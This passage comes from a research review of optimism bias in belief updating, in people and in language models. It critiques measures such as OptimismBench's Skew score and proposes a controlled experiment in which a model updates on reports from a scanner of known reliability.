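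Some evidence also suggests that the asymmetry depends on circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it, and the bias faded in the pandemic group. If the bias were only an artefact of the task, it might be expected to appear in both groups. But the groups also differed in their first estimates and in their confidence in the base rates, and either difference could change the size of an artefact.

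### Neutral events

*Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported the asymmetry for neutral events too. Across its experiments, people revised their probability estimates more when the estimates had been too high than when they had been too low. Researchers would have called this optimism if the events had been unpleasant. If the asymmetry came from wanting good news to be true, it should have disappeared for events people did not care about.

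Garrett and Sharot disputed the result in 2023. They pointed out that the base rates averaged about 30% on a scale from 0% to 100%, which favours downward revisions. They also objected that the main statistical analysis did not allow the asymmetry to vary from person to person, which can make a chance difference look significant. When they combined the data from all four experiments, the bias was not significant in three of the four alternative analyses. However, the p-values in those three were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which are not good evidence that there was no asymmetry.

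Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent and base rates centred on the middle of the scale. The average upward and downward revisions did not differ significantly. Two other analyses of the same data showed larger upward revisions, but Garrett and Sharot report that a third agreed with the direction found by Burton and colleagues.

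The two results are compatible if low base rates caused the earlier asymmetry. In that case, the new experiment does not refute the claim that a design with low base rates can make people look optimistic when they are not, because it removed the low base rates. A study of optimistic updating therefore needs neutral events with the same base rates and response scale as its good and bad events.

### Points, proportions and log-odds

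Equally strong evidence for and against an event can move its probability by different amounts, even when the strength of the evidence is known exactly. Suppose a Bayesian puts the chance of an event at 20%, or odds of 1:4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3:4, which is 42.9%. Equally strong evidence against the event, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, changes them to 1:12, which is 7.7%. The estimate moves almost twice as far in the first case as in the second.

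Correcting for this by dividing each revision by the room available reverses the asymmetry instead of removing it. An estimate of 20%, for example, has 80 points of room above it and 20 below.

| Measure of the revision from 20% | Upwards | Downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22.9 | 12.3 |
| Share of the available room | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Change in log-odds, in bits | 1.58 | 1.58 |

If the event is an illness, an upward revision is bad news, so this unbiased agent looks pessimistic when revisions are measured in percentage points and optimistic when they are measured as shares. If the event is winning a prize, the agent looks optimistic in percentage points and pessimistic in shares. Only log-odds correctly show that the agent weighed both pieces of evidence equally.

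Starting at 50% avoids the problem, since the same evidence moves the estimate 25 points either way. Researchers can also balance the starting points. From 80%, the estimate moves up 12.3 points or down 22.9, so an experiment with equal numbers of trials at 20% and 80% would show no asymmetry on average. But people and machines choose their own starting estimates, which may not be balanced.

Small differences between answers near 0% or 100% become large differences in log-odds. Moving from 98% to 99% is as big a change in log-odds as moving from 50% to 67%, so an agent that rounds its answers to whole percentages can appear to ignore strong evidence or overreact to weak evidence. An answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and gives no usable measurement. Experiments that keep beliefs between about 10% and 90% reduce these problems.

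### Signals of known reliability

Economists avoid much of the dispute over base rates by telling people exactly how reliable the news is. For example, participants might take a test and estimate the probability that they scored in the top half. They then receive a signal about whether they did, knowing that it is right 75% of the time. A favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/3. Bayes' rule then gives a definite revision for every starting estimate.

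This also solves the sorting problem. The signal's content determines whether the news is good, so an error in the participant's first estimate cannot move a trial between the good-news and bad-news categories.

Researchers can then estimate separate weights for good and bad news with a regression:

change in log-odds = b₁ × log likelihood ratio of good news + b₂ × log likelihood ratio of bad news + error

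Each trial brings either good or bad news, and the term for the other kind is zero. A Bayesian has a weight of 1 on both good news (b₁) and bad news (b₂). Someone whose weights are both 0.5 is conservative but not optimistic. If b₁ is larger than b₂, the person gives good news more weight than bad. Someone who moves from 50% to 70% after a favourable signal and from 50% to 35% after an equally strong unfavourable one has weights of 0.77 and 0.56, and so is both conservative and optimistic.

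The equation assumes that people keep their earlier belief intact and add the news to it. Suppose instead that they weigh the news correctly but let their earlier log-odds shrink by a fifth, so that an estimate of 80% would fall to 75% without any news. Starting from 80%, they would appear to give a favourable signal a weight of 0.75 and an unfavourable one a weight of 1.25. They would therefore look pessimistic, whereas they would look optimistic if they started from 20%. To separate this shrinkage from asymmetric updating, researchers put the new log-odds on the left of the equation and include the old log-odds on the right as a term with its own weight.

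Studies with better measurement still disagree about whether people update their beliefs asymmetrically. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The good news-bad news effect*, told people how they compared with others in intelligence and attractiveness, and found that they followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad. *Managing Self-Confidence* reports a similar asymmetry when egos are at stake, whereas Coutts found the opposite one. In another experiment, people who preferred one outcome only because it paid more money showed no asymmetry.

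One possible explanation is that people protect their opinion of themselves but have no general tendency to believe in outcomes that pay well. This explanation fits three of these findings but not Coutts's finding that people gave extra weight to bad news. For a machine whose good outcomes are the ones that earn more reward, the experiment with money is probably the closest human comparison, and it gives little reason to expect an optimism bias.

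### Which confounds carry over to machines

The same arithmetic of probabilities applies to machines. A language model's answers, like a person's, can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a set of rare misfortunes can make an unbiased model look optimistic. The choice between measuring revisions in percentage points and in log-odds matters as much for models as for people.

Random error carries over too, but it is easier to handle. A researcher can ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations, use some of the answers to sort the news, and use the others as the starting point for measuring the revision, so that a chance error in one answer doesn't affect both steps. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem, because the model may then repeat an answer that depends on an accident of wording.

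People know things about their own lives that a researcher cannot see. A researcher testing a model can instead ask about a fictional person and put all the relevant facts in the prompt. But the model will have learned about real diseases and crimes during training, so it may have good reason to discount an invented base rate, as Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants may have done.

Forgetting the base rate is less of a concern with models than with people, since it can stay in the prompt. But if the model's previous estimate is there too, the model may stick to it for consistency. The researcher can remove that estimate and ask again in a new conversation, which is impossible with a person who remembers giving it.

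Some precautions in the human studies have no clear equivalent for models. In their 2017 study, Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of 200 volunteers because their questionnaire answers suggested depression. Researchers also often ask participants whether they have already experienced an event, such as a burglary. A model has no such experience to control for, but it has learned from what people write about these events, so the emotional wording of a question could still affect its answer.

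A language model may also tend to raise its estimates whatever the news. Researchers can check for this by asking half the time for the probability that the event will *not* happen, as Sharot and colleagues did. A preference for higher numbers would raise the implied risk under one wording and lower it under the other, whereas an optimism bias would favour good news under both.

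## How language models state and revise the probabilities of good and bad events

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* reports one of the most direct tests of how a language model revises a probability after good and bad news. Zeng and Zhang took intensive-care records, made the patients' latest breathing measurements better or worse, and recorded how much a model changed its estimate of each patient's risk.

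The records covered 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. At several points during each patient's first day, the model estimated the probability that the patient would need ventilation within 24 hours. For 4,545 pairs of consecutive points, the researchers left the measurements and the model's assessment from the first point unchanged and made up measurements for the second that showed the patient either worsening or improving. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, needed more supplementary oxygen and had less oxygen in the blood. The improving versions applied the same changes in reverse.

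Subtle evidence changed the breathing rate by 4 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation by 2 percentage points and the oxygen supply by 1 litre a minute. Moderate evidence changed them by 8, 4 and 2, and strong evidence by 14, 7 and 4.

| Evidence | Average rise after worsening | Average fall after improvement | Gap | Gap after dividing by the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.8 points | −0.030 |
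| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 19.7 points | 0.158 |

The model therefore responded more to bad news than to good news, the reverse of an optimism bias. The last column divides each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%. On this measure, only the subtle evidence shows a small gap in favour of good news.

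Adding a statement that there were no new measurements left the estimates unchanged, and repeating the old measurements changed them by only 0.74 points on average, so longer prompts did not by themselves raise the estimates. The asymmetry after strong evidence appeared both for patients who later needed ventilation and for those who did not.

All these results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, which answered without writing out its reasoning. Zeng and Zhang tested seven other models elsewhere in the study, but not for this asymmetry.

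### Equal changes in measurements are not equal evidence

Dividing by the available room does not put good and bad news on an equal footing, for the reasons given in the previous section. Log-odds are better. Suppose the model first puts a patient's risk at 40%, a starting point that roughly reproduces the last column of the table. The average revisions then correspond to these changes in log-odds:

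| Evidence | Worsening | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.96 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Moderate | 1.87 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Strong | 3.11 bits | 1.98 bits |

At every strength of evidence in this example, the model changes its estimates more when a patient seems to be getting worse than when a patient seems to be improving. The limits of the probability scale do not seem to explain the gap, though an exact calculation would convert each patient's estimates separately.

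It is still uncertain how strong the evidence was. "Matched" means equal and opposite changes in the measurements, within limits that kept the values physiologically possible. An oxygen saturation of 96% can fall by 7 points to 89%, which is alarming, but can rise by only 4. A patient who receives 1 litre of oxygen a minute cannot need 4 litres less. If someone breathes 18 times a minute, 14 more breaths would be a sign of distress, but 14 fewer would leave only 4, which is dangerously slow. In a different part of the study, Zeng and Zhang themselves counted a move further outside the range of 12 to 20 breaths a minute as deterioration.

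For a patient with nearly normal measurements, the improving version was therefore often weaker evidence than the worsening one, and the mismatch grew with the size of the change. This could explain why the gap also grew, and why, after strong evidence, the gap as a share of the available room was 0.324 among the patients with the lowest initial estimates and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the other three groups. Patients whom the model considered low-risk probably had the most normal measurements, so their measurements could improve the least.

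A doctor who updated perfectly might therefore show some of the same asymmetry. To estimate how much, researchers could use the hospital records to find how often patients with each set of measurements later needed ventilation. A statistical model fitted to those outcomes would give a likelihood ratio for each change in the measurements, which they could compare with the language model's revisions.

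The results also do not rule out a general tendency to revise probabilities upwards, because Zeng and Zhang never asked for the probability that a patient would *avoid* ventilation.

The model's earlier assessment, which stayed in the prompt throughout, itself had a large effect on new estimates. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's measurements fixed and changed only the risk that the prompt stated as the earlier assessment. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26.2 points, although the prompt gave no reasons for the earlier number. When the prompt asked the model to consider the current evidence first, the earlier assessment had slightly less effect, but the estimates were no more accurate.

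### Advice for and against the model's own answer

To measure the effect of an earlier answer, researchers need to know how confident a model was before it saw that answer again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this confidence with two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. They calculated it from the scores the model assigned internally to the answers "a" and "b", rather than asking the model for a percentage. They first rescaled the scores so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on a large set of questions.

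The model then received a second prompt, which either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The same prompt gave advice from another language model and the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google.

When the adviser gave no answer, showing the model its own first answer made it overconfident by 21 percentage points, and it never changed that answer. When the first answer was hidden, the model's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched answers 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible.

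Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 56% (from odds of 3:1 to 9:7). With its first answer hidden, the average 2.58-fold overreaction mentioned earlier would lower its confidence to 27%. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 87.5% but would rise to about 89%. In log-odds, the model's revision is 2.5 times the Bayesian one after contrary advice and 1.1 times after supporting advice, so the asymmetry in this example does not come from the probability scale.

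With its first answer hidden, the model usually switched when an adviser no better than a coin flip disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser was 70% accurate, an ideal learner would switch only if its confidence was below 70%, but the model's threshold was 96%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they add that deference alone would not explain why advice supporting the model's answer had close to the proper effect.

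The model still gave too much weight to contrary advice when it could see the first answer. After subtracting the average boost from seeing the answer, the researchers found that the model's confidence still moved twice as far as it should have. The two effects partly cancelled, so a researcher who looked only at the final confidence could have missed both.

Showing the model its first answer made it less likely to change that answer, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another language model. In a task where the model had to identify an even number, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown.

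*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that choice-supportive bias grew when the agents perceived themselves as in control. This resembles the finding that people learned asymmetrically only from choices they had made themselves.

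### Why agreement is not good news

None of this is optimism in the sense of favouring good outcomes, because the advice was for or against an answer, and an answer can predict something good or bad. When the question is a city's latitude, for example, neither 16.8 nor 25.3 degrees north is a better outcome for the model.

Suppose a model predicts that a drug trial will fail. Evidence of success is then good news that contradicts its prediction, while evidence of failure is bad news that supports it. A model that gives too much weight to contrary evidence will look optimistic in this case, but it would look pessimistic if it had predicted success.

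Showing a model its own forecast has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gives the trial a 60% chance of success and then sees evidence that favors either success or failure by a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule it should move up to 75% or down to 43%. If seeing its own forecast of success adds 5 points in both cases, it ends at 80% or 48%. It seems to have moved 20 points on good news and only 12 on bad news, even though it weighed the evidence correctly.

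### Asking about both success and failure

In *OptimismBench*, a much larger comparison of models, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured the probabilities that models state without being given any news. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, businesses and exercise routines, and asked each model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. One scenario described a student who had attended most classes but still found some topics unfamiliar, and the two questions asked how likely the student was to pass and not to pass.

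They then calculated a score, which they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Of 16 models from eight companies, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

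These differences are fairly stable. Across six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages for the same model. Rewording the general instructions did not reverse the bias in the models tested.

However, the score does not measure optimism. Removing the brackets gives:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The score measures how far the sum of a model's probabilities for success and failure is above or below 100%, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%.

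A model could have a positive score because it over-rates whatever the question asks about. Asked whether the student will pass, it might think mainly of reasons to pass, and asked about failing, mainly of reasons to fail. Let p be the reasonable probability of success, v the model's optimism and a the amount by which it over-rates any outcome it is asked about. Its two answers are then:

P(success) = p + v + a

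P(failure) = (100 − p) − v + a

Adding them and subtracting 100 leaves 2a, because the optimism, v, cancels out. A model that raised every chance of success by 20 points and lowered every chance of failure by 20 points would therefore score zero.

The opening example in *OptimismBench* has this problem. It describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and says the 15 points missing from the total show a distortion. Many readers would call those answers optimistic, but the benchmark scores them −15, which it classifies as pessimistic.

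### Splitting the score in two

Cho and Koshiyama partly address the problem by reporting six models' answers about success and failure separately. They define classical optimism as an average above 50% for success and below 50% for failure. None of the models meets this definition.

The table gives these averages. The last column is the mean of each model's two estimates of success, which are its answer about success and 100 minus its answer about failure. Taking this mean cancels out any tendency to over-rate whatever the question asks about, but it does not cancel out optimism.

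| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Sonnet's answers imply a slightly higher chance of success than those of Haiku and Gemini Pro, even though Sonnet is classed as a pessimist and the other two as optimists. The scores span nearly 21 points, while the values in the last column span 5. These figures come from a pilot with five runs per question, so the small remaining differences may not be reliable.

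Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score reflects inflation of both answers "rather than directional optimism". They describe Haiku and Gemini Pro as moderately optimistic because those models gave high probabilities of failure, which would normally suggest pessimism. They also say Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but this assumes 50% was the right average answer. The scenarios have no known outcomes, so Sonnet's 43% could be too low, too high or correct.

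The study's control tests do not rule out that the score reflects a tendency to over-rate the probability of whatever event is asked about. When a scenario stated the relevant probability, every model repeated it and scored zero, but this tendency would also disappear if the answer were in the question. Changing the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" changed the score by less than two points, which is evidence against a wish to please the user but not against over-rating.

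A pilot applied the same formula to recommendations from seven models. Six had negative scores, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But a model that rates a course of action at 30 out of 100 and the alternative at 40 also scores −30, because it recommends neither strongly.

### Before and after post-training

To find out whether post-training affects the score, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the chat models made from them.

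| Model | Base score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

After post-training, the score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Since the two models in a pair share the same initial training, this is good evidence that post-training changes how models answer such questions, and that the direction of the change depends on the model family. The comparisons are weaker for the two Llama-3.1 models, whose base versions gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and for Mistral, whose base model did so only 11% of the time.

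Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, but their table records a change in the sum of two answers. After post-training, the combined probability that Gemma-2-2b gave to success and failure rose from 82.5% to 136%. This is a large loss of consistency, but it could occur without any change in optimism. Across the eleven pairs of base and chat models, post-training brought the sum closer to 100% in five and moved it further away in six. Publishing the two answers separately for each pair would show whether the chat models also became more optimistic.

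### A sentence of good or bad news

*OptimismBench* mainly scores the probabilities that models state, but a smaller test in the same study comes closer to measuring updating. The researchers added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario and compared GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates with those they gave for the original. Favourable sentences moved the estimates by 13 to 15 points and unfavourable ones by 7 to 10.

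This looks like an optimism bias in updating, and it appeared even in Sonnet, one of the two models that the benchmark labels pessimistic. The average estimates were near the middle of the scale, so a lack of room for downward revisions probably doesn't explain it. But Cho and Koshiyama do not describe trying to make the good and bad sentences equally strong, and some pairs look unequal. For one startup, the good news was that it had kept several customers through multiple contracts, while the bad news was that its expenses had been growing "almost as quickly as its revenue", so revenue was still growing faster.

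In another pair, the founder had either ten years of industry experience or no previous startup experience. The second fact is true of many founders, so it should probably change an estimate less. If the favourable sentence had a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and the unfavourable one 1/1.4, a Bayesian who started at 50% would move up 14 points or down 8, much as the models did.

The models also responded inconsistently as the evidence got stronger. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models sequences in which each step should have moved the probability further in the same direction. In English, 28% to 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. By contrast, almost all of Qwen3-8B's revisions in intensive care grew with the strength of the evidence, perhaps because numerical changes are easier to rank than sentences. This inconsistency does not by itself favour good or bad news, but a study would need many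 items to detect a modest asymmetry despite it.

### Related tests

Other recent experiments measure updating without varying whether the news is good or bad. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models on evidence for the prosecution and the defence. The models approximated Bayesian updating fairly well but deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers. This correlation doesn't rule out an asymmetry, because a model that halved the weight of one side's evidence could still rank the cases in nearly the right order.

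The δ-NLI dataset supplies sentences that strengthen or weaken a claim, which could be useful in tests of optimism bias. But *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that some later work with the dataset required only that a model's probability move in the right direction. A model whose probability moved 20 points on good news and 2 on bad news would pass.

In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), all eight models updated their moral judgments asymmetrically in response to opposing cues, mainly when the cues were distant. This finding belongs with the results on contrary advice, because neither side of a moral question is a better outcome for anyone in particular.

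The wording of a question can affect a language model's response even when the evidence stays the same. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people's changes of belief with those simulated by six language models. Positive or negative phrasing of the topic affected two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but had no meaningful effect on the people. In a test that always asks for the probability of the good outcome, such an effect could look like optimism.

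## An experiment that separates optimism from its confounds

To detect optimistic updating, a researcher has to change whether news is good or bad without changing how strong it is as evidence. None of the experiments described so far on language models' stated probabilities did this. The design below does it with an invented machine part, and requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its answers.

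### The task

In the prompt, the researcher describes a machine that contains a part of either type K or type M, picked at random with stated odds. A scanner then reports the part's type. The scanner is right two-thirds of the time whichever type the part is, so a report of K has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of K. After reading the report, the model gives the probability that the part is type K.

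The researcher varies only what depends on the part's type. In one version, the model is running a project that will succeed if the part is type K and fail if it is type M. Another version swaps the two types. In the neutral version, the type determines only the colour of a label inside the machine. "The scanner reports type K" can therefore be good news, bad news or neither, while the sentence and its strength as evidence stay the same.

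*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar method with people. A computer selects one of two urns, and the participants' payment depends on which one it selected. The payment gives them a reason to prefer one urn without changing the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. A language model has no use for money, so the prompt has to make success the goal of its task, for example by awarding points for it.

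Some trials concern the model's own project, and others concern another team's project, whose result doesn't affect the model's points. If the model favours good news equally in both, it is optimistic about projects in general. If it does so only for its own project, the cause could be either running the project or having a stake in it. The researcher can separate these by adding a version in which another team runs the project but its result affects the model's points.

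A rival's project provides a further check. The model loses points if the rival succeeds. An optimistic model should therefore give extra weight to evidence that the rival will fail, whereas a model that simply associates projects with success would give extra weight to evidence of success.

### Starting probabilities and separate conversations

The researcher sets the initial chance of success at 30%, 50% or 70% equally often, to separate optimism from confirmation bias. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports that people gave extra weight to informative signals that confirmed the direction of their earlier belief. A model with the same bias might give confirming evidence a weight of 1.2 and contrary evidence 0.8. It would look optimistic when it started at 70%, because good news would confirm its belief, and equally pessimistic when it started at 30%. An optimistic model would give good news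 more weight than bad news from both starting points.

The researcher asks for the starting and revised probabilities in separate, new conversations. The second conversation includes the odds and the scanner's report but not the model's earlier answer, because that answer could affect the new one, as it did with the ventilation estimates. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* found an effect almost as large, 24.5 points, when the model estimated whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

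In some trials the scanner gives no reading. Any change in the model's answer must then come from random variation or small differences between prompts. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* used a similar baseline, in which the adviser gave no answer and the model could not see its own earlier answer.

### Wording, models and temperatures

The researcher randomises which letter stands for success, which type the prompt mentions first, and which type the question asks about, so that a tendency to give high numbers cancels out.

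Each scenario also needs several wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions in a test of models' behaviour. It counts each question, rather than each paraphrase, as an independent observation because a model tends to answer paraphrases similarly. Counting every paraphrase separately would overstate the precision of the result.

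The choice of scenarios and models matters more than the temperature, judging by Cho and Koshiyama's scores for stated probabilities. Differences between models accounted for 35.3% of the variation in the scores, and differences between scenarios for another 24.2%. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the scores of the two models tested at both settings by no more than one point. Those scores do not measure updating, so a new experiment should still include at least two temperatures, along with models from several developers and dozens of scenarios.

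### A worked analysis

The numbers in this example are invented. A model starts at 50% and receives a scanner report that is right two-thirds of the time. The table shows its average answers, converted into the probability of success. Nothing succeeds or fails in the neutral version, so the researcher pairs each report with the identical report from the project version.

| Version | After the favourable report | After the unfavourable report | Weight on favourable report | Weight on unfavourable report | Gap |
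|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own project | 70% | 42% | 1.22 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 68% | 33% | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

Each report is worth one bit, and 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the weight is the size of the new log-odds in bits. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which gives a weight of 1.22, the base-2 logarithm of 7/3. A Bayesian would move to 67% or 33% and have a weight of 1 on both reports. The gaps in the last column are calculated from unrounded weights.

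The optimism effect is the gap for the model's own project minus the gap in the neutral version, or about 0.69. Subtracting the neutral gap removes any asymmetry unrelated to the outcome. If the model had also answered 70% and 42% in the neutral version, the effect would have been zero, even if the project answers looked biased on their own.

Most of the model's optimism consists of discounting bad news. For its own project, it gives unfavourable reports 0.56 less weight than in the neutral version and favourable reports 0.13 more.

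The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of scenarios. Suppose each of the four weights varies independently between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect then has a standard deviation of 1, and 100 scenarios give a margin of error of about 0.2. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.69, but a margin of 0.05 would require about 1,600 scenarios. With several starting probabilities, the log-odds regression can estimate the weights for all versions together.

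### Checking the test

Before drawing conclusions about a language model, the researcher should run the test on simulated agents whose biases are known. One should be an exact Bayesian that answers the way a language model does, including any rounding. Suppose it starts at 30% and rounds to the nearest ten points. It should move to 46% after good news or 18% after bad news, but it answers 50% or 20%. These answers give weights of 1.22 and 0.78, a false gap of 0.44 in favour of good news. Starting at 70%, it has an equally large gap in favour of bad news. The two gaps cancel if the starting probabilities are balanced, and subtracting the neutral version's results would remove them even if they aren't. A researcher who used only the project version and a starting point of 30% would wrongly call this agent optimistic.

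The researcher also needs a deliberately biased agent to check that the test can detect bias. A simulated agent could give bad news about its own project half its proper weight and treat all other news correctly. The analysis should then return an optimism effect of 0.5.

A harder check is to plant the bias in a real language model by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). The researcher would train several copies of the model, each with a different share of examples that show too small a revision after bad news. Kaplan used this approach for a different problem, fine-tuning two models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He also compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, and calculated how large a change the test could have missed. If the scanner test fails to detect a planted effect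 of 0.2, a result of "no optimism" in an ordinary model does not rule out an effect of that size.

Kaplan found that the effects of the harmful training were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed them. For the same reason, the scanner test should report separate results for the model's own project, another team's and a rival's.

Parameter recovery extends these checks to a wide range of simulated agents. These should include agents that let their starting probability drift towards 50%, since *Fooling Yourself* found that people do this while overreacting to informative signals. If the researcher also fits learning rates to choices, they should do the same for the simulated Bayesian, because Godara found a false bias in such an agent.

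### Results that would count against optimism

Several results would point to a different explanation, even if the model revised its answers unevenly.

| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The neutral version shows the same gap | An asymmetry unrelated to whether the news is good |
| The model favours good news from 70% and bad news from 30% | Confirmation bias |
| The gap reverses when the question asks about the other type | A tendency to give high or low numbers |
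| For a rival's project, the model favours evidence of success | An association between projects and success |
| Both weights are equally far below 1 | Conservatism |
| The model gives bad news more weight, but only when it has a stake | Pessimism |

An effect close to zero with a narrow margin of error would also count against optimism, provided the model used the scanner's reports. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, DeepSeek 7B answered the questions about as well as the other models but did not follow the advice it received. A model like this would show no gap in the scanner test because it would give every report a weight near zero.

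The model might also treat the scanner as less reliable in some versions than in others. The researcher can check by asking the model, in further conversations, how often the scanner is right. If the model gives the stated figure in every version but still discounts bad news about its own project, a difference in the scanner's perceived reliability is a less likely explanation.

### Choices as well as beliefs

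The researcher can also use the same scanner reports to study choices. Suppose the model chooses between a bet that the part is type K and a lottery with a stated chance of winning the same prize. By varying that chance, the researcher can find where the model switches from one to the other. If it switches at 55%, its choices imply a 55% probability that the part is type K. A general taste for risk should not affect this result, because both options pay either the prize or nothing.

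However, a model that already gains if the project succeeds might bet on failure as insurance, which would shift its switching point. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* has a similar difficulty, since its payments leave the best answer unchanged only if participants are risk-neutral. Keeping the prize small relative to the points for success, and comparing the switching points with those in the neutral version, would show how much insurance matters.

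A model's stated probabilities and its choices can give different results. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on an investment task. In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained three-quarters of the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, and the model could learn from the payouts whether the stock was good or bad. Before each choice, the model saw an image and described past events it associated with the image. The instructions made clear that the image had nothing to do with the investment.

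Each step up a ten-level scale of image cheerfulness nevertheless raised the share of choices for the stock by an average of 1.68 percentage points. That comes to 15.1 points over the nine steps from the lowest level to the highest, though Zheng multiplied by ten and reported 16.8. The stated probability that the stock was good rose by only about 0.03 points per level, which was not statistically significant. It averaged 49%, close to the Bayesian figure of 50%.

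A researcher who inferred beliefs from the choices would therefore have concluded that cheerful images made the models more optimistic about the stock. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its average payout in dollars is 10p − 5, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. The models chose the stock in 46% of rounds, far more often than their own stated probabilities justified. The pattern remained when Zheng renamed the stock and bond "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", though the images affected the GPT-5 models less.

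The experiment did not test for optimistic updating, since the images contained no news about the stock. The difference between choices and beliefs may depend partly on timing, because the models chose straight after describing the image but gave their probability only after seeing the payout. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the images had a small but statistically significant effect on it. In the scanner experiment, the researcher can avoid this problem by copying the conversation after the report, then asking for a probability in one copy and a choice in the other.

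Zheng also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on positive or negative text. The version trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on negative news. With restaurant reviews as the training text, the figures were 51% for positive reviews and 42% for negative ones. These models would be useful additional controls. If the training had changed only their willingness to take risks, their stated probabilities in the scanner test should show no optimism effect.

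### Agents that learn by changing their weights

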